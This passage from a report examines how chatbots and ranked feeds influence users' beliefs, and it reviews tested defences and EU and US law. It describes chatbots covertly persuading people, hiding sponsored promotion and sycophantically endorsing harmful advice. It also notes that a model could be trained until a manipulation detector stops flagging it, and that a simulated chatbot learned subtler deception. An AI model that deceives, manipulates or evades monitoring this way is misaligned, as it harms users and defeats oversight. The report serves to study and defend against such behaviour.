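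They also found that the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they cannot say why. The models changed, but the people who leave ratings, or users' willingness to discuss personal problems, may have changed too.

### How could anyone measure autonomy?

Thumbs-up ratings and time spent are poor measures of autonomy, since both can rise as it falls. Researchers have several alternatives.

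Stated regret is the simplest to measure, because researchers can just ask people about it. Endorsement after reflection is more demanding, because a person must still approve of a belief or habit after learning how it came about. For habits, researchers can approximate this by asking people to choose in advance, as participants did when they set limits for the next day. Allcott and colleagues suggest using the same test to tell addictive features from merely engaging ones. If people would turn off autoplay for tomorrow but use it today, it is probably addictive.

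Diversity of sources measures whether a user hears from people who could correct her, and ability to quit is whether she can stop when she decides to. The replication studies tested ability to quit by setting a limit.

These measures can produce opposite results for the same person. The table applies them to a user whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy and to a student who stays on Instagram because her friends are there. Some entries are guesses about a typical case.

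| Measure | The convinced user | The student |
|---|---|---|
| Stated regret | None, so autonomy looks intact | Some, because she thinks she wastes time there |
| Endorsement after reflection | Likely to fail if she learns that the chatbot would have agreed with the opposite claim too | Passes, because leaving alone would cost her friendships |
| Diversity of sources | Low | Could be high |
| Ability to quit | Unknown | Low, but because of her friends and not a lack of self-control |

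The convinced user is based on the Claude study, in which most people who took on distorted beliefs still expressed belief in them rather than regret, so a measure of regret would miss them. The student fits Sunstein's conclusion that many people use social media because others do, and know they would be better off if everyone used it less. A test of whether she can quit would group her with people who cannot stop scrolling, but a screen-time limit would not solve her problem.

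For beliefs, endorsement after reflection seems the best of these measures, because it can detect an influence that the user hasn't noticed. It is also the hardest to use, because researchers would have to know how the belief arose and explain this to the user, and even then someone deeply attached to a delusion may endorse it. Diversity of sources is easy to count but weak on its own, since someone can read ten newspapers and trust none of them. For habits, choosing in advance works well as a measure for someone acting alone, but researchers would also need to ask people like the student what they would choose if their friends made the same choice.

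### Choosing to delegate

People can exercise autonomy by handing over a decision. They let doctors choose their treatment and accountants fill in their tax returns, usually for good reasons. A woman with a job and children may prefer to have a chatbot summarise a council report and draft her letter about it. If she reads the letter and agrees with it, it would be patronising to rate the conversation as a loss of autonomy.

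Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They do not consider deference or the loss of a skill a problem in itself. A person who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has not lost autonomy, because she did not need the skill to see the world accurately or to act on her values. They also acknowledge that users' high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to others, and not only a weakness for flattery.

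Patients have safeguards that chatbot users lack. Medical training and professional ethics oblige a doctor to act in the patient's interests, and a patient can ask for a second opinion. A chatbot's user does not know how its developer weighed her approval against accuracy, or whether an operator has told it which side to take. She can check the letter it drafts for her before she sends it, but if she lets it decide what to think about the charge, she has much less to check and is also relying on whoever set the chatbot's objective, someone she did not choose.

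## Which defences have been tested?

Defences against unwanted influence can train users, change what they see on the screen, change the model or ranking system, or let outsiders check what the company is doing. Randomised trials have tested training and on-screen warnings, though most measured the effect within a single session. Developers' tests mostly measure what a model writes, and audits mostly measure what a system shows people, so neither usually shows whether users end up with better beliefs.

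### Training users

Aydin (2025), in *Think First, Verify Always*, tested a three-minute lesson on 151 Americans. The lesson taught people to think a problem through before turning to an AI, and to check important information against an independent source. A control group had an equally long lesson on passwords, updates and backups. In an 18-item test immediately afterwards, trained participants averaged 65.3% and the control group 57.4%, a difference of about 1.4 items, or 0.52 SD.

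This is a weak test of protection against manipulation, because participants only said what they would do in situations described to them. The largest gain was on ethical questions, which Aydin scored partly against the principles the lesson taught. Trained participants were only 4 points better at judging whether news claims were true, a difference that could be due to chance.

Prebunking, also called psychological inoculation, has had much larger trials. People see a weakened example of a misleading claim or technique, with an explanation of what is wrong with it, before they encounter the full version. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people to test how long the protection lasts.

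| Format | Effect immediately | After about 29 days | After about 29 days, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one false claim, that climate scientists disagree about global warming | 0.74 SD | 0.28 SD | 0.48 SD |
| Game about six manipulation techniques | 0.78 SD | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about manipulative emotional language | 0.30 SD | 0.23 SD | 0.25 to 0.44 SD |

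The effect of the text had roughly halved after eight days, and the effect of the game was no longer significant after nine. The results for video are less clear, because the paper's discussion also describes the video's effect as losing significance within two weeks. How much people remembered predicted lasting protection better than how motivated they felt. The most effective reminder explained the technique again, while one that only warned again about misinformation added little. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, says that the effects of prebunking last at least a week and can last three months or more with reminders.

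Training could also reduce belief in false posts by making people distrust everything. Suppose that before training, the woman believes seven of ten true posts and four of ten false ones. If she believes five true posts and two false ones afterwards, she has mainly become more sceptical, but if she still believes seven true posts and only two false ones, she has become better at telling them apart.

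Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes two studies in which psychological inoculation mostly made people more sceptical. Proponents of inoculation responded by reanalysing 33 of their experiments, with 37,025 participants. Their reanalysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), reports that games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more sceptical overall. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation lowered belief in false items by 0.36 SD and raised belief in true ones by 0.20 SD, whereas general distrust would have lowered belief in both. However, inoculation did not detectably reduce people's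 willingness to share false items.

People who need training may also not want it. In the *Inoculation hesitancy* experiments, participants thought they were better than the average person at detecting misinformation and were reluctant to accept training from sources they did not trust. A platform accused of manipulating its users would therefore be poorly placed to train them.

### Warnings before a conversation

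Prebunking trials mostly use headlines and posts, which cannot respond when a reader objects. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning against chatbots that argue back. The warning was that someone can prompt a chatbot to persuade people, and that the chatbot may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, it reduced the chatbots' effect on political attitudes by about 48%, or an average of about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

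In the second experiment, some participants also learned which position the chatbot would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. Trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes only immediately after the conversation and did not test whether the warning made people resist a chatbot that gave accurate information.

Earlier experiments found that warnings did not protect people from slanted writing assistants. The difference may be that a person can argue with a chatbot, whereas an assistant's suggestions become part of the person's own text.

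Telling people only that they were talking to an AI did not make it less persuasive in one experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot shifted people's views by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. A third group saw the same label but also saw the chatbot's instructions, including one to conceal its aim, and their views shifted by 6.3 points.

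The plain label failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Disclosing the instructions also made people more willing to punish the campaign, which gives a campaign a reason not to disclose them. If the car park company's chatbot displayed its instruction to argue against the parking charge, the woman could discount its arguments, but she would have to trust the company to display the real instruction.

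Disclosure may also work less well for shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book, with a fifth of the books randomly designated as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with an ordinary search engine and 61.2% with a chatbot that promoted those books. When the chatbot's sponsored books were labelled "Sponsored" and people were warned in advance, the rate was 55.5%, which was not statistically significantly different from 61.2%. A chatbot can still describe sponsored books more warmly when they are labelled.

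When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but users were much worse at identifying the sponsored books. A company could accept fewer sales in return for a lower risk of discovery.

### Labels during a conversation

Smith and colleagues tested labels on a manipulative chatbot's replies to people seeking everyday advice, such as how to manage money. After the chatbot's third reply, participants in the labelled group saw a warning and a short tutorial. From then on, each manipulative reply had a tag below it naming the type of pressure. Participants could click to highlight the relevant words and read an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim. Participants' beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim with the labels and 15.3 points without them.

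Participants' confidence in their answers rose by about 11 points in both groups, so the labels changed what people believed without making them less confident. About 40% of the labelled group's messages contained no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. Smith and colleagues worry that labels could make people feel safe continuing a conversation they ought to leave.

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested labels from a separate detector, which appeared as an animated dog that barked at suspicious replies. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. At set points, the chatbot used manipulative techniques such as flattery or favouring one hotel.

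| What participants saw | Share of steered choices that followed the chatbot |
|---|---|
| No defence | 71.7% |
| A briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| A briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Live warnings they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warnings had a statistically significant effect. Half of the unprotected group chose a hotel with a higher price and a lower rating, compared with 13% of the group that saw these warnings. But each group had only 30 people, too few to show that dismissable warnings work better than a briefing. The warnings also did not make people noticeably better at spotting manipulation, since 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative reply.

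### Could labels work without the developer's help?

Smith and colleagues' interface displayed labels based on a private plan that the chatbot wrote before each reply, naming the tactic and aim it would use. An uncooperative developer would not share such a plan. When the researchers used an AI classifier to detect tactics from the text alone, its agreement with human judges was barely above chance, at 0.01 to 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two human judges scored only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other, so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as manipulation.

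The barking-dog detector did better, matching the experiment's script on about 80% of replies. But the script made the manipulation fairly obvious, for example by having the chatbot claim to remember the smell of bread. The detector also looked for the same five patterns the researchers had told the chatbot to use. A detector would have nothing suspicious to highlight if a chatbot steered the woman by leaving out towns where trade grew. A developer could also train a model until the detector stopped flagging its replies, much as the simulated booking chatbot learned a subtler deception.

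Labels could also discredit honest argument. Smith and colleagues' list of tactics includes the appeal to authority, so a careless detector might flag a chatbot for citing the council's own survey. Whoever controls the labels could also use them to undermine arguments they dislike. People who saw the labels rated the chatbot as less capable and less ethical, but neither labelling study included an honest chatbot for comparison. The barking dog gave about four alerts per person at points where the script contained no manipulation, but the study's main measure covered only choices that the chatbot was steering. A better trial would randomly assign people to honest and manipulative chatbots, each with correct labels, wrong labels or none. Until someone runs one, labels are best treated as a promising way to reduce persuasion, not as a proven way to improve judgement.

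### Tests before release

Developers can test a model for manipulation before releasing it. The quickest tests run many conversations and count suspicious replies. One of them, DarkBench, found manipulative patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues. Developers can use such tests to compare models, but the tests do not measure whether the replies change anyone's mind. Experiments like those in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measure both how often a model produces manipulative replies and whether they change people's minds, but they require human participants and take longer.

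Tests for sycophancy usually check whether a model changes a correct answer when the user disagrees, or whether it approves of conduct that most people would condemn. OpenAI promised such tests after withdrawing its sycophantic update. Average scores can still hide behaviour aimed at a few people, as they did in the simulations where only 2% of users were exploitable.

AI laboratories also disagree about whether manipulation needs a formal threshold. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added one to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model's abilities require extra safeguards. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. It doesn't specify how large the change must be, so it is unclear whether a 12-point shift after one conversation would count. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed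 persuasion from the risks tracked by its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, and said it would address persuasion through its usage rules and Model Spec.

### Written policy and measured behaviour

Human agency has been a core value in OpenAI's Model Spec since the October 2026 revision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls the Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The company justifies the order in which models obey OpenAI, operators and users by saying it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom".

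This protects users better against a model's own agenda than against an operator's. Users still rank below operators, so a model committed to human agency could follow the car park company's hidden instruction.

The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but only tests can establish how they actually behave. Researchers could ask the same question as users with opposite opinions and compare the facts in the replies, or add an operator's slant and check whether the model conceals it. A further experiment by Aydin illustrates how far models can depart from their instructions. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested the "think first, verify always" lesson as a set of instructions for seven language models. The instructions almost stopped models from adopting false roles. But when a conversation contained planted false claims, six of the seven models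 repeated them more often after being told to verify them. For one version of GPT, the rate rose from 56.7% to 78.7%.

### Letting users choose the ranking

Users who distrust a platform's ranking may be able to switch to a different feed. X offers a chronological one, and the social network Bluesky lets people subscribe to feeds built by other users. The woman could choose one that favours local reporting, although its builder would then become a controller too.

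Few people seem to want the simplest alternative, a feed without personalised recommendations. About a quarter of participants in the 2023 trial on X were already using the chronological feed, and one in five people in the six-country survey said they would turn off personalised recommendations. Some people may not know the option exists.

Switching feeds may also do little. Moving people from a ranked feed to a chronological one had no detectable effect on their political attitudes on either X or Facebook. Researchers assigned the feeds in both trials, so the trials measured the effect of the ranking, not of having a choice. More ambitious options could rank posts by users' stated preferences or by prosocial qualities, or penalise rankings that shift users' preferences, but people would still have to find and select them.

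### Audits, data access and browser extensions

In an independent audit, people outside the company examine its system. They can ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly, collect the posts that volunteers see, or read any code the company publishes. An audit protects users only if someone acts on its findings, and no trial has measured whether people who use audited systems hold more accurate beliefs.

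Some questions require data that only the company has, such as what it showed to millions of people and which version of its ranking algorithm it was using. Meta supplied such data for the 2020 election studies, but companies can withdraw access. In 2023 Twitter ended free access to its data tools, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to track public posts.

Browser extensions avoid part of this problem because they can record or reorder a volunteer's feed without the platform's permission. The longest experiment using them ran for up to six months, far longer than any trial of chatbot labels. However, extensions generally work only in desktop browsers, and many people use phone apps. Extensions can also rearrange only what the platform sends. Companies can object too, as Facebook did in 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension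 collected political adverts from volunteers.

Governments could also run defences. Van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025) propose teams of people and AI systems that would detect foreign influence campaigns, expose them or remove their posts. The researchers have not tested the idea on people, and they acknowledge that users would feel censored if a team removed their messages.

### How the defences compare

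| Defence | Evidence from people | Main costs | Dependence on the controller's goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and prebunking | Many trials, mostly on false posts and headlines, with some effects lasting a month | A few minutes, plus reminders | Low, since schools or charities can provide it |
| General warning before a chat | About half the persuasion, measured once | Very little | Low if a third party displays it |
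| Disclosure of a chatbot's instructions | About half the persuasion, measured once | A worse opinion of the sponsor | Very high |
| Labels based on the model's own plan | 78% less movement in belief, measured once | Interruptions, and possible harm to honest argument | Very high |
| Labels from an independent detector | Fewer steered choices in one small trial | False alarms and loss of privacy | Low if it can read the conversation |
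| Tests before release | Some experiments on people, but mostly tests of models | Staff time and delayed launches | High, since the developer decides what to do with the results |
| Written policy | None by itself | Very little | Very high |
| User-chosen ranking | Trials of assigned feeds, with little effect on opinions | Effort, and sometimes less reliable content | High, since the platform decides which options to offer |
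| Audits and browser extensions | Extension trials of up to six months, but none on whether audits protect users | Research funding and volunteers' privacy | Moderate, since the platform can restrict access |

The labels and disclosures that most reduced persuasion depended on information that a dishonest controller would withhold or falsify, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures of a chatbot's purpose should be binding and open to audit.

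## What do laws and courts require?

Many defences against unwanted influence need the cooperation of the company that runs the feed or chatbot, which a law or court can compel. The European Union bans some manipulation by AI systems and makes large platforms assess the risks of their feeds. The United States relies more on lawsuits and state laws, mostly to protect children. Nearly all of these rules protect people's health, money or choices, and few would stop whoever controls a feed or chatbot from changing what people believe about a public issue.

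### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans companies from supplying or using an AI system when all of the following are true:

- **Technique.** The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- **Distorted behaviour.** The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to.
- **Impaired decision.** People become appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and take one they would not otherwise have taken.
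- **Significant harm.** That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Breaching the ban can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* recommend reading the ban narrowly.

The ban does not require intent. Under the guidelines, it can cover a system that learned to manipulate people because human raters rewarded it for doing so. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider took appropriate precautions. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Regulators may consider how many people it affects, but the effect on each individual must be significant, so they cannot add up small shifts in many people's opinions to meet that threshold.

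The table applies the ban to three kinds of system. No court has ruled on these examples, so the entries are judgements about what would probably happen.

| | Engagement-ranked feed | Sycophantic chatbot | Covertly slanted assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Disputed | Possible, if precautions were poor | Likely, because the operator hides its aim |
| Distorted behaviour | Possible, through overuse | Clearest in the reported delusion cases | Possible in conversations on the chosen subject |
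| Impaired decision | Hard to identify one | Yes, if the user acts on dangerous advice | Possible, if the user signs a petition |
| Significant harm | Unlikely for most adults | Likely in serious cases | Unlikely from a petition |
| Probable result | Usually escapes | Escapes in ordinary use, but not in serious cases | Usually escapes if the slant is political |

The guidelines mention addictive design as a possible cause of anxiety, depression and insomnia, so the ban could in principle apply to feeds. But quitting Facebook improved people's emotional state only slightly on average. A regulator would have a stronger case if it could point to a teenager whose feed had shown them hundreds of videos about self-harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that obeying other EU laws on platforms and personal data can help a company show that it complies with the ban.

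The Commission's closest example to a sycophantic chatbot is a well-being assistant that encourages users to exercise without rest or water. The ban would cover it if some users were likely to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, even if the provider never intended the harm. The chatbot that advised Eugene Torres to take more ketamine looks similar. OpenAI could defend its April 2025 update by arguing that it withdrew the model quickly. A regulator could reply that none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

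The car park company's hidden instruction is the most deliberate manipulation of the three. Telling only true stories about struggling shops would not necessarily excuse it, because the guidelines draw on consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a distorting way. However, the woman who asked about parking would lose nothing by signing a petition, and the guidelines treat effects on opinions and beliefs, and wider harm to society, mainly as additions to harm that individuals suffer. The ban might therefore not cover a deliberate campaign that misleads a town, even though it could cover an unintended effect of training that injures one user.

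### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, including social networks. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The DSA fits feeds better than standalone chatbots, which do not publish other people's posts.

Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free, informed decisions. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because people could take its paid blue tick to mean that X had verified who ran the account.

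Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria by which they rank content and why some matter more than others. It does not expressly require them to publish numerical weights, so a platform might comply without telling users how many likes a reply is worth.

Under Article 38, very large platforms must offer at least one feed that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. That feed could still rank posts by engagement, for example by showing everyone the most-clicked ones. Platforms must also preserve a user's choice of feed. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to a profiled feed after they had chosen another one.

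Australia plans to require platforms to let people opt out of algorithmic ranking. The option would respect users' wishes, but judging by the trials on X and Facebook, it may not change their opinions much.

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to minors, mental health, elections and public debate. The Commission can prove a breach by showing that a company failed to examine a risk properly or to take reasonable measures against it, without having to find a user whom the feed harmed. This makes the DSA much easier than the AI Act to apply to a feed whose effects vary from person to person.

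### The TikTok cases

The Commission issued its first preliminary finding on addictive design on 6 February 2026. In *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports the Commission's view that TikTok's infinite scroll keeps "rewarding" users with new videos and can put them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July, the Commission issued more preliminary findings, on the protection of minors.

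A third set, on 6 November, concerned the ranking itself. The Commission objects to "rabbit holes", in which watching videos about sadness or body image leads TikTok to recommend more of them. It thinks TikTok neither assessed this risk adequately, as Article 34 requires, nor took effective measures against it under Article 35 (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). TikTok's own assessments had identified some of the problems, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). Officials told journalists that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, and that the case was "addressing a business model".

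Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the European Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time, give more weight to users' explicit preferences and make its controls easier to find. The Commission considers TikTok's existing "not interested" button ineffective. TikTok calls the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual revenue.

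Unlike a warning label, these remedies would change what the feed optimises for. But ranking by stated preferences has its own drawbacks, as Milli and colleagues found with political tweets. Someone absorbed in videos about sadness may say they want more of them, so this approach would not prevent every rabbit hole.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, have not yet taken positions. If they adopt it as drafted, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force, and the Commission will be able to fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

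The proposal would extend the ban on deceptive design beyond platforms. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would apply to every business with an online interface for consumers, which could include a chatbot company. Because the law would cover only commercial practices, it might apply to the car park company's shopping assistant but probably not to a campaign group's political chatbot.

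The draft also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", which matters because free feeds make money from attention without selling users anything. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this and the draft's recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. However, those circumstances must be grave enough to impair judgement, so being tired at the end of the day might not count.

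Article 17 would mostly require companies to let users turn off autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. The Commission considered requiring such features to be off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that relying on an off switch leaves users to protect themselves, as cookie banners do. She notes that 58% of the consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in.

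People who respond to consultations are not typical users, but the worry about defaults is reasonable because many people who want to use an app less fail to do so. Turning the feature off by default would help people who never open the settings, as well as those who plan ahead and would use an off switch.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for running apps that were addictive and harmful to young people. Scientific American's *Do you think these social media apps are addictive?* calls the trial the first of its kind. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known in court as K.G.M., had used YouTube from age six and Instagram from age nine. She blamed the apps for depression and body image problems.

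Her lawyers argued that the companies had negligently designed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters, and failed to warn of the dangers. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Meta and YouTube said they would appeal.

These sums are tiny for such companies, but the trial was a test case for thousands of similar claims. Its result does not bind other juries. Jurors had to decide whether negligence was a substantial factor in one woman's suffering, not whether the apps harm the average user. The small average effects found in experiments are compatible with severe harm to a few people.

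### Why plaintiffs sue over design

Section 230, a 1996 US law, stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of material that someone else provided. If K.G.M. had sued over particular videos, the companies could have used the law to seek dismissal. Her lawyers instead argued that the companies had built a dangerous product, whatever anyone posted on it.

The distinction is hard to apply. Companies can argue that any harm comes from the content, because nobody would scroll for hours without it. Plaintiffs can reply that the same videos would do less damage if the feed ended. In 2023, the Los Angeles judge allowed negligence claims over addictive features to proceed. A federal judge handling related lawsuits ruled that Section 230 blocked some design claims, including one about endless feeds, but allowed others, such as claims about weak parental controls.

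The companies' other main defence is the First Amendment, which limits the US government's power to restrict speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated platforms' choices about which posts to display, when based on their own standards, as protected expression. It left open whether the First Amendment also protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and engagement ranking comes close to that description.

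The two defences can work against each other. If a ranking is the platform's own speech, the First Amendment may protect it, but Section 230 covers only material from other people. A federal appeals court reasoned this way in 2024, in a case about a ten-year-old who died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking "challenge". Chatbot companies have a weaker claim to Section 230 because their models generate the replies. They have also argued that the replies are protected speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of a lawsuit over a boy's suicide. The parties later settled the lawsuit.

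### Companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users that the companion is not human. If a company knows a user is a minor, California also requires it to remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. California legislators removed a provision against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, so the final law does less about engagement optimisation than the original bill.

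A Washington State law passed in 2026 will require companies, from January 2027, to prevent chatbots from using manipulative techniques to prolong emotional relationships with minors, such as acting distressed when a user wants to leave. In the experiments on goodbyes, this kind of response made people stay longer.

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published in September 2026, would require providers of companion apps and general chatbots to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out two difficulties. Dependence may develop over months of conversations that each look harmless, so a provider would struggle to test for it before release. The proposal also does not expressly address training, which may be what makes a chatbot so agreeable.

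The KIDS Act would also, by default, stop chatbots from using what a minor told them in earlier conversations. This could weaken minors' attachment to chatbots. The draft makes an exception for safety, because a chatbot that couldn't use a minor's earlier mention of suicidal thoughts would be dangerous.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how the companies make money from engagement. Such orders gather information and do not accuse a company of breaking the law. The answers could show whether a company's engagement targets shaped its chatbot's behaviour, which outsiders can rarely establish.

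### Who and what the rules protect

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force | People at risk of significant harm |
| Digital Services Act | In force, with the TikTok findings still preliminary | Platform users, especially minors, as well as elections and public debate |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Consumers |
| KIDS Act | Proposed | Minors |
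| California and New York companion laws | In force | Users at risk of suicide, with extra rules for minors in California |
| Washington companion law | Passed, effective January 2027 | Minors, and users at risk of suicide |
| Australia's opt-out | Planned | Users' choice of feed |

Minors receive the most protection, probably because few people object to limiting companies' influence over children. Elections receive less protection, mainly through the DSA's risk assessments. Systems intended to influence how people vote also count as high-risk under the AI Act. This classification imposes duties such as risk management but doesn't ban them.

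None of these rules protects accurate belief or calibration directly. If a feed made the woman 95% sure that the charge would close shops when the evidence justified only 60%, she would have no obvious legal claim. A law that gave her one would require a court to decide how confident she ought to be.

### Does regulating influence endanger speech?

Critics of such laws have good reasons to worry. A company facing a large fine for repeatedly recommending videos about sadness could most easily comply by showing fewer of them, including those in which people describe how they recovered. Vague terms such as "manipulative" encourage companies to remove anything doubtful. Protecting minors may require age checks that make it harder for adults to read anonymously. And officials who decide what threatens public debate may decide in their government's favour.

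Supporters of regulation can reply that the law can require a stopping point in a feed, a lasting choice of feed or disclosure of an operator's instructions, whatever the posts are about and without judging opinions. Whoever controls a feed also already decides which speech people see, often in secret, so a feed is not neutral just because it is unregulated.

This reply works well for rules on choice and disclosure, but less well for the TikTok case, which depends partly on which subjects the Commission considers harmful. Even a neutral-looking change, such as ignoring viewing time, would help some speakers and hurt others. A federal appeals court reached a similarly mixed conclusion in September 2025, when it let California enforce most of a law that restricts addictive feeds for minors but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from them by default.

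The DSA's duty to reduce risks to public debate is the most open to political abuse. Courts and outside researchers could detect such abuse only if they saw the Commission's evidence and reasons. Requiring disclosure carries much less risk of abuse, because a law could make the car park company reveal its instruction without any official having to rule on whether parking charges close shops.
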